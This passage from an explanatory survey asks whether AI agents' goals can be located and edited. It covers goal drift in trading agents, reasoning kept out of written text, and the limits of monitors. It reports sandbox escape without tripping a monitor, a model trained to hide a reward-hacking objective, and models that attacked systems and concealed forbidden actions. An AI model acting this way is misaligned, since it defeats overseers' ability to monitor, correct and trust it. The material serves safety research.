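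On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map reconstructed from the model's activations. In those cases the agent may have been heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were, so a wrong move in the behavioural results need not come from a wrong goal. However, the agent's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed maps, which means the maps are an imperfect record of what the model was using.

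A second probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next one | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

After the model wrote its reasoning, the activations contained more information about the next move and less about later moves. But the probe did better than chance even before the model wrote any reasoning, so part of the plan was already in the activations.

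The probe could find walls in the activations as well as the goal square, so finding the goal there does not show that the agent pursues it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a second grid, in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else, and copied activations from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers changed it, but only at the symbols of the grid or at the last token before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's symbols is close to editing the grid itself. In this agent, editing the text was a much more effective way to change the destination than editing any one layer.

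### Keeping to a goal under pressure

The grid-world agent had a short task and no one trying to distract it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested a language agent on longer tasks, in which it managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, gave it one of two goals, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No investment served both goals. During the simulation, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

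Arike and colleagues measured goal drift, or how far an agent's investments move away from its assigned goal. If an agent normally puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal but only 60% when under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. With an ordinary statement of the profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With the emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so they drifted in both directions, not just towards a goal they already favoured.

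A more forceful prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift in every model. With this prompt, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues also found that drift grew as the models became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in the text.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored drift at each step as

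drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that suit the other goal, and T is the total. An agent with 70% in suitable stocks and 30% in the others scores 0.3. Under the original pressure, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero for 30 steps.

Newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal for 30 steps, then gave its whole history and the original goal to a newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini needed a prompt stating that the budget included the stocks it already held.

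Inheriting drift in this way is somewhat reasonable, because the simulation sent messages of praise after an agent had drifted, so the history could look like evidence that the firm approved of the new direction. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room, nearly all the models recovered from an inherited history. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task probably made this easier.

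### Changing the goal partway through

In one experiment, Menon and colleagues came close to directly testing whether changing an agent's written goal changes what it pursues. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions, left the history as it was, and watched the next ten steps.

The GPT and Gemini models switched to minimising emissions immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the reasoning version of the same Claude model usually switched. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. The sentence in the prompt was a controllable goal in this task only for the models that switched. An engineer who read "minimise emissions" in another model's prompt could have been wrong about what the agent would do next.

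The emails and news in the second phase also pushed these agents towards profit, so their old history was not the only influence on them. Menon and colleagues changed the prompt without telling the agents, so their result doesn't show whether telling them would have helped.

In a further test, they left the profit goal in the system prompt and put the emissions goal in a user message straight after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. The Gemini models usually followed the user message, even though they had responded reliably to a rewritten system prompt. This is a problem for the second premise. The program determines where the goal goes in the prompt, but how much that position matters depends on the model's training, so different models in the same program can resolve the same conflict differently.

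### Models that have learned to be agents

The premise that the model has no information about its role was already doubtful for many agents and is now hard to defend. Arghal and colleagues' prompt begins, "You are controlling an agent". An agent's prompt also usually lists its tools and the results of its earlier actions, and a model could infer its situation from those without being told.

The model also learns from its training. Arike and colleagues mention that developers fine-tune models for autonomous behaviour, adjusting their weights on tasks where they act for themselves. Suppose a developer has a model control the delivery robot during training and rewards it for each parcel that arrives. This strengthens whatever outputs led to successful deliveries. The model learns how its words move the robot, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed it would not understand.

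It also brings back the problems that a written goal was supposed to avoid. If most of the training parcels went to rooms with wide doors, the reward would reinforce going to wide doors as well as going to the correct address. The engineer can still write "room 14" in the memory, but the model that interprets those words has learned from a reward.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to struggle with tasks that need practice. They suggested adding separate modules that learn narrow skills from reward while the language model continues to plan, so that the reward would not train the language model itself. A developer who trains the language model on whole tasks loses this protection but usually gets a more capable agent.

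The fixed weights also offer less protection against hidden plans than they seem to. A model that made the same hidden choice whenever it received similar text would not need to store a plan, because it could work out the same plan again on every call. This removes a reason to think that models could not carry out a hidden plan, but it is not evidence that they have one.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

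People who read an agent's memory see only what the model writes. This matters less if the model can't do difficult reasoning without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, has measured how much reasoning they can do without writing it out. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

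The times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. Mathematics problems also have clear answers, and a model that can solve one without writing out its reasoning may not be able to plan a long project that way. But the results mean that a model could now make a fairly demanding comparison of two plans and write down only its conclusion.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they had trouble doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the test does not show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

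AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing when initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning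 as they become more capable. If so, the improvements that make language agents more useful also make their written plans a less complete record of their reasoning.

This affects the third number in the table of risks most, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered it on the grounds that people, or weaker AI systems, could detect dangerous plans by reading them. AISI tested a different kind of monitor, which checked a model's actions but did not read its reasoning. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its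 safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

### Checking the model with other models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer several further safeguards. One is for developers to keep an older, well-understood model as the planner and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. The older model would be less able to reason silently. But developers have mostly not kept older planners, because a stronger model makes a more capable agent.

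They also suggest having a model such as GPT-4 rate how dangerous each plan is before the agent acts on it. The model would catch openly harmful plans, but it would miss a plan whose written steps were harmless and whose purpose was not in the text.

Another suggestion is to run, say, ten copies of the model and act only when they all recommend the same plan. This protects against a random error in one copy, but not against a preference they all share. In Arghal and colleagues' layout with two routes, each run had a 67.3% chance of taking the route with the key. Ten copies choosing independently at that rate would all agree only about 2% of the time, and almost always on the route with the key.

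Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede more about situations that nobody foresaw. They imagine that an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its operators, discovers an unknown intelligent species and harms it by continuing to dig. They accept that this would be a form of goal misgeneralisation, but point out that a human crew might keep digging too, and expect that the agent would at least write down its reasons. AISI's and OpenAI's results make it less certain that those reasons would be the ones that determined its choice.

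### The robot's address and its log

Suppose the delivery robot is a language agent. Its prompt contains the sentence "Take the parcel to room 12" and a log of the trip so far, with its repeated plans for reaching room 12. An operator changes the room number in the sentence to 14 but leaves the log unchanged. Judging by Menon and colleagues' results, a robot built on one model might turn towards room 14 at once, while a robot built on another might carry on to room 12.

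An engineer can test whether the sentence or the log determines where the robot goes by making them name different rooms. In one trial, the sentence names room 14 and the log describes a trip to room 12. In another, the rooms are swapped. If the robot goes to the room in the sentence both times, as capably as before, the sentence is a controllable goal. If it goes to the room in the log, the operator's edit has changed a stored goal that no longer determines the robot's behaviour. The program might then need to start a new log whenever the address changes, or add a line saying that someone has redirected the parcel.

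Mixing the texts would not reveal a preference that comes from the model's training. The robot might reach room 14 every time but prefer a corridor where it can pick up an access card it doesn't need, even though nothing in its memory mentions cards. To detect that preference, the engineer would have to compare trips with and without a card in the corridor, as Arghal and colleagues did with the keys. Both tests are worth repeating whenever someone replaces the language model, because a new model may respond differently to the same address and log.

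## Modules and goals inside trained networks

The grid-world agent sometimes took a key it did not need, although its prompt contained no instruction to collect keys. If that preference came from training, it was encoded somewhere in the model's weights. Engineers do not decide which connections in an end-to-end trained network will handle maps, grammar or goals. Anyone who wants to change the network's goals therefore has to find out whether it has separable parts and whether any of them determines those goals.

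### Cutting a network into clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. This property is close to what Simon meant by near-decomposability. The measurement has four steps.

1. Turn the network into a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose weight is the connection's strength, ignoring its sign.
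2. Divide the points into *k* groups, usually 12, with a method called spectral clustering. It looks for a division that cuts through as little weight as possible. Finding the very best division would take too long, so the method approximates it.
3. Score the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut.
4. Randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the reason must be how training arranged the weights, since the copies contain exactly the same ones.

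The n-cut of groups X₁ to Xₖ is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total weight of the connections that leave group i. vol(Xᵢ) is the total weight of the connections at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the group. Dividing the n-cut by *k* gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it.

Simon's building illustrates the range of possible scores if its four cubicles stand for neurons and the rates of heat flow between them for connection weights. Grouping the cubicles by room gives an n-cut of 2 × 0.02/2.02, or about 0.02, which means that 1% of each group's weight leads outside the group. Grouping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 instead gives an n-cut of 1.98, with 99% of the weight leading outside.

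Filan and colleagues mostly studied small networks that classify pictures of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After the main training, they pruned the networks, removing weak connections until 90% were gone. They trained some with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The table shows a version of the experiment with ten groups, ten networks per row and 320 shuffles of each network.

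| Pictures | Dropout | Weight leaving the groups | The same, after shuffling | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Digits | Yes | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 70% | 73% | 9 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 65% | 73% | 10 of 10 |

The effect is consistent but small. Even in the most clustered of these networks, about two-thirds of the weight leads out of the groups, so they are far less decomposable than Simon's building. When the researchers divided the networks into only two groups, none was significantly more clustered than its shuffled copies.

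Results for larger networks were mixed. Six well-known image classifiers, trained by other researchers on the large ImageNet collection, were all more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Medium-sized networks trained on a smaller set of colour photographs usually were not, unless the researchers had both trained them with dropout and pruned them.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one task, the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so 7 and 8 made 5. The second task should favour a network that processes each half separately before combining the results. Networks trained on it were more clustered relative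 to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of the other networks, so the results only partly support the idea.

Engineers can also encourage clusters. Penalising poor clustering during training lowered the n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, but their accuracy on new pictures fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. A method that takes less computation assigns each neuron one of ten random labels before training, then multiplies the strength of connections between neurons with the same label by 4.6 and of all other connections by 0.6. Simple networks that started this way ended up more clustered and just as accurate, but the method had much less effect on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

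The measure depends only on the weights, so it does not show what any group of neurons does. A cluster could have no function that a person could name.

### Specialised neurons in language models

Work on modules in language models has mostly started instead from functions and looked for the neurons that serve them. In the human brain, language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about physical objects each depend on a distinct network of regions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that almost everyone has this broad layout, whereas the side of the brain that handles language varies between people with no apparent disadvantage. That would make sense if any system learning to be intelligent tends to develop specialised parts. Language models offer a test because nobody builds the divisions into them, and the paper finds that they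 develop a modular organisation too. Specialisation had already appeared in much simpler networks in 2019, when Yang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on several tasks and some groups of neurons became active during only one of them.

It is less clear why the groups form. One explanation is that separate groups keep computations learned at the same time from interfering with each other. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) criticises earlier research for examining only finished models, and tracks the groups as they form early in training. Neurons that come to dominate a task receive more than twice as much of the training signal as those that lose out, but their weights do not change correspondingly more. This is evidence against a simple account in which neurons with an early lead extend it by learning faster. The groups depart from their initial pattern only in subjects where the model's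 predictions are improving. Filan and colleagues similarly found that clusters in image classifiers developed as the networks learned.

*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, into groups and matches each to a recognisable skill. One of the groups covers programming when there are ten, but this splits into narrower groups when there are twenty, including one for analysing and debugging code. Groups for programming, mathematics and science lie close together, and those for linguistics and translation often form a hub where other groups meet.

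The researchers chose the number of groups, so it is not a fixed property of the model. They inferred each group's function from language models' summaries of the text that activated it most strongly. A group that is active whenever the model reads code may be necessary for programming, or may only respond to code. Researchers can test this by switching the group off and checking whether the model gets worse at programming and at little else.

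### Experts that may not be specialists

Some language models have parts that look like modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The output of such a layer is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the layer's representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for most experts. If a layer has eight experts and the router gives two of them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer runs only those two on that token. The model can therefore store a great deal while using only part of it for each token.

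The mixture-of-experts design is meant to reduce computation, although its name suggests a panel of specialists. An expert may end up handling a type of token, such as punctuation or the beginnings of words, instead of a subject like medicine. The router also chooses experts afresh for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer, so a single medical question may pass through a large share of the experts.

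*EMO* (2026) describes a way to make the experts specialise by subject. During training, all the tokens in a document have to use the same limited pool of experts. The model learns to use different pools for different kinds of text, without subject labels. It performs as well as an ordinary mixture of experts, and a small fraction of its experts still works when the researchers remove the rest. This is stronger evidence for functional modules than activity alone, because the removed experts can't be contributing.

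These divisions separate skills and subjects. A model could use the same medical experts to help a patient or to mislead one, so finding them does not reveal which it will do.

### Moving the cheese

The best-known attempt to find and change a goal inside a network used a much simpler system, trained by reinforcement learning to run through mazes. During training, the reward was drawn as a piece of cheese and was always near the top-right corner. When experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

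*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for the source of this behaviour. At each layer, the network turns the picture of the maze into a stack of grids called channels, in which each number describes one region of the picture. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese, with unusual values at its position.

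The researchers then changed those values. When they wrote a large number at a different place in a channel, the network often moved towards the matching place in the maze, as it would towards cheese. In some mazes, changing one of the layer's 32,768 values was enough. They could also redirect the network by copying in the cheese channels from a run in which the cheese was somewhere else.

The edits gave only partial control. They worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner, and moving the cheese in the picture worked better than editing the channels. This is partly because several channels carry the cheese's position, so after an edit to one of them the others still contain the true location. The pull towards the corner also remained.

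Mini and colleagues found where the network represents its target's position. Editing that position, like changing "room 12" to "room 14" in the delivery robot, left the network's ability to navigate mazes largely intact. They did not find a setting that would make the network look for something other than cheese. In the grid-world language agent, by contrast, copying a single layer's activations did not even change the next move.

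### Plans that nobody programmed

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull them, so one push into a corner may make a level impossible, and planning ahead helps. Two groups studied recurrent networks that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in planning procedure.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a map of the network's intended moves, and this map often improved when the network had extra time to compute before acting.

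Bush and colleagues also altered this plan to check that the network used it. In levels designed to have a short route and a long one, they added the activity pattern for the long route to the network's activations, and the network usually took the long route.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how such a network builds its plans. Certain channels each stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. Connections between the channels extend paths step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form.

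These studies located plans and part of the process that produces them, which is much more than a target's position. But changing the plan changed only the route, and the task stayed the same. The network gets the target squares from the picture of the board, but the aim of getting boxes onto them seems to be built into the same connections that work out the paths and give the network its skill. Nobody has shown that one can remove the aim and keep the skill, as one could with a destination in Soar.

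### An audit for a hidden objective

An investigator can tell from a maze or a Sokoban board what to look for, but may not know a language model's goal in advance. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could discover a goal that researchers had planted in a model.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not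 to admit to this tendency.

Four teams who did not know the objective had up to three days to find it. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The fourth team could only question the model and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

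Four teams are a small sample, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The successful teams identified an objective well enough to describe it and predict what the model would do. They did not have to remove it, and the contest gave no evidence that changing a single feature could remove it.

Developers outside an experiment may not know which part of the training data caused a problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that can work without that data. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe the model's activations at some point in a text in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which encourages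 the first copy to include the information the second needs.

In a test where automated investigators examined a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those using other methods, and they could succeed without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being evaluated, although its written output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings. However, the tool's training does not reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description that reads well still needs to be checked against other evidence.

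### Replacing the target of a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that developers could give an AI system the goal they want by editing it directly, if interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a network, became good enough to read any concept or process. He calls this retargeting the search, and it rests on two assumptions.

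The first assumption, a version of what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the system ends up with an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network, which can look for ways to achieve whatever target it is given. Developers would find both and set the concept as the search's target.

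If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its developers chose rather than one that training happened to produce. Developers would still have to choose a suitable goal, a problem known as outer alignment. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly as it forms during training, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values".

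A general search would make the goal controllable in the strict sense, because the same skills would serve any target. Wentworth argues from human behaviour that such a search is possible. In the comments on the post, he lists jobs a colleague had done over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He concludes that something in the colleague's mind constantly accepts new targets, but adds that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act out of habit.

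### Whether there is a search to retarget

One critic in the same discussion thought the second assumption was probably false, because it makes a very specific claim about how intelligence works, that there is a separate search process, and the arguments for it seemed weak. Searching also takes a lot of computation. A network that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its intelligence lies in which plans it generates, and those may already suit the old goal.

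Wentworth replied that good search methods do not work by guessing plans and checking them. The A* algorithm, for instance, explores the most promising routes first, using a rule of thumb to estimate the remaining distance. The critic answered that such rules are specific to the goal, so a developer would have to change the rules as well as the target. Wentworth thought that many of them depend only on the environment. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but works as an estimate for any destination in any maze. A system could also generate such rules itself by relaxing the constraints of the problem it faces.

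Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any target, but its speed comes from specialised rules for judging whether a position is likely to win. Those rules would be of little use to someone who wanted it to finish with as many pawns as possible, and they would also have to recompute its endgame tables. Similarly, a retargeted AI might understand human values but be poor at working out which actions serve them, and competitors that kept their original goals could outperform it. Wentworth accepted that specialised methods are often faster, but expected the most dangerous systems to be general ones.

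The two sides came closest to agreeing on how a search would fit into the whole system. Suppose a trained delivery robot uses a general search to reach room 12, and the search calls itself to solve smaller problems, such as opening a door. If an engineer set room 14 as the target of every call, the robot would no longer open doors. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call. The first critic agreed that this could work in such a system, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller role.

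The Sokoban networks provide some evidence for each side. They developed a process that resembles search, although nobody designed them to, which makes the second assumption more plausible than it was in 2022. But that process consists of connections that encode how boxes move, and there is no sign that it could serve a different kind of goal. These were small networks trained on a single game, so a general system might well differ. The maze network shows that writing a new target into a network can work in practice, but that other copies of the old target, or a competing tendency, can partly undo the effect.

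The critic also objected on practical grounds that retargeting can't make use of partial knowledge, because it requires the developer to find the right concept and the right process. Partial knowledge could still be useful in a method such as debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even a crude tool could help one of them show that the other's neurons for dangerous biology are active.

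### What interpretability can do in December 2026

Researchers disagree about how close they are to that kind of knowledge. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. The field had come to doubt this partly because a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in the network's design and in the tools of the time. Later design improvements made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none, with no change in the network's size or training data.

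Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers can start looking for goals by studying individual neurons. But a goal may depend on thousands of neurons working together, and the maze network had several copies of even a readable target.

Two of the largest research groups have become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems where it could measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety within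 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was going on inside a model when it did such things, and they may not be able to learn this from its written account.

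According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Training is not a dependable substitute for editing a goal directly, either. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

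## Designs that confine the goal to one part

Engineers cannot yet reliably find a trained network's goal and replace it, so some researchers would rather design systems with the goal in a known place from the start. Yann LeCun would put it in a cost module. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a small, largely fixed system that steers a much bigger learning system. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor with no goals, and Eric Drexler would replace a single general agent with many limited services.

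### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system with six modules.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world |
| World model | Predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to |
| Cost | Scores how bad each state would be |
| Actor | Looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost |
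| Short-term memory | Stores past states and their costs |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task |

The cost module has two parts. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost.

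To plan, the actor proposes actions a₀, a₁ and so on, and the world model predicts each state from the one before:

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

The actor then adjusts the actions to make the total cost as low as possible:

F = Σₜ [IC(sₜ) + TC(sₜ)]

IC is the intrinsic cost, TC is the critic's prediction, and the sum covers every predicted state up to the end of the plan. The agent carries out the first part of the plan, observes the world again and replans. The short-term memory records each state and the intrinsic cost that followed it, and the critic learns by reducing the difference between that cost and its earlier prediction.

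CLARION and Psi also have drives, but LeCun's agent uses its cost to compare whole plans. The safety claim is that training can give the agent new skills but cannot rewrite its basic drives, because the terms of its intrinsic cost are fixed. The fixed part, though, covers only a little of what people would want from a well-behaved machine. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and says that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Social norms would therefore be in the critic, which has to learn and can learn wrongly.

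### A delivery robot with a faulty critic

If the delivery robot used LeCun's design, an operator could change its destination through the configurator, which would raise the cost of being anywhere but room 14. At the next round of planning, the actor would search for the lowest-cost way there. The penalties for collisions and for an empty battery are terms of the intrinsic cost, which the operator could not rewrite. But the configurator also sets the weight of each term, so a bad setting could make the robot do very little to avoid collisions. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals, but for a single destination an engineer could set the cost by hand.

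The destination therefore looks controllable, but the robot's treatment of people on the way may not be. The robot can reach room 14 by a short route through a kitchen where people carry hot drinks, or by a longer route around it. The task cost represents time, and the harm is the intrinsic cost that collisions and spills would later cause.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Task cost | 2 | 4 |
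| Actual later harm | 5 | 1 |
| **Correct total** | **7** | **5** |
| Harm the critic predicts | 1 | 1 |
| **Total the planner uses** | **3** | **5** |

The robot goes through the kitchen because of this critic's scores, when correct scores would have sent it on the long route. The fixed cost module is unchanged and would still register a harm of 5 after an accident, but the planner has to choose before the accident happens. An observer who knew only the robot's routes would conclude that it was pursuing speed and had little regard for people.

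The critic can learn from its mistake. If each trip closes a fifth of the gap between the prediction and the actual harm, the prediction rises from 1 to 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and then 3.36. The short route scores better until the prediction passes 3, so the robot goes through the kitchen four times before it changes its route. Four trips may be acceptable if the harm is spilt coffee, but not if it is a death. If the fixed module has no sensor for the harm, the critic never learns. Overestimates can also last, because a robot that wrongly predicts harm on a safe route will avoid it and so never get the experience that would correct the prediction.

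To prevent more accidents, an engineer has to correct the critic's prediction for the kitchen. Increasing the weight on predicted harm wouldn't help. With a weight of *w*, the total is 2 + *w* for the short route and 4 + *w* for the long one, so the robot prefers the kitchen however large *w* is. Raising the penalties inside the fixed module wouldn't help straight away, because the critic learned from the old ones.

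Even that may not be enough, because a perfect critic would still approve the short route if the world model predicted an empty kitchen. LeCun's actor can also learn a fast policy from its own plans and then act without planning. An old habit could then survive a change in the costs, as a compiled rule can in Soar. By controlling the fixed evaluator, the engineer can influence what counts as harm, but what the robot pursues also depends on what the critic, the world model and the actor have learned.

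### How much of LeCun's design exists

Researchers have built parts of this design. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. An operator shows the system a picture of the desired result, and it looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the picture. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar settings 65 to 80% of the time. The picture is a stored goal, the predicted outcome's distance from it is the cost, and changing the picture changes what the arm does. This is good evidence that a planner with a replaceable target can work on short tasks. However, the system had no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator, so these results don't test the parts that the safety claim relies on.

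LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI, because he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI has $1.03 billion in funding, and that work published in May by researchers close to LeCun supported the theory behind his training method but found current models brittle. In November, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a model, developed with LeCun, that can respond during planning when an object weighs less than expected or the lighting changes. This could help when the system makes a wrong prediction about the kitchen, but it wouldn't help with a critic that misjudges correct predictions.

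No one seems to have published a system with all six modules, so apparently no one has tested whether a fixed intrinsic cost would keep a capable agent safe.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Even a perfect critic would only predict the intrinsic cost, which could itself be wrong. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody solves the hard technical problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost module. The obvious candidates are dangerous. For example, if designers make human pain a cost, a sufficiently capable agent could reduce it by keeping everyone sedated.

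Byrnes's own model of the brain, set out in a series of posts in 2022, has a similar division. The learning system, which includes the cortex, makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain and starts with almost no useful knowledge. The steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely ready-made from the genes.

1. The learning system produces the thought.
2. Learned predictors estimate what would follow in terms that the steering system can use, such as a sweet taste.
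3. The steering system combines these predictions with its own signals from the body, such as hunger, and rewards or discourages the thought.
4. If the reward is high enough, the person gets up. What happens next trains the predictors.

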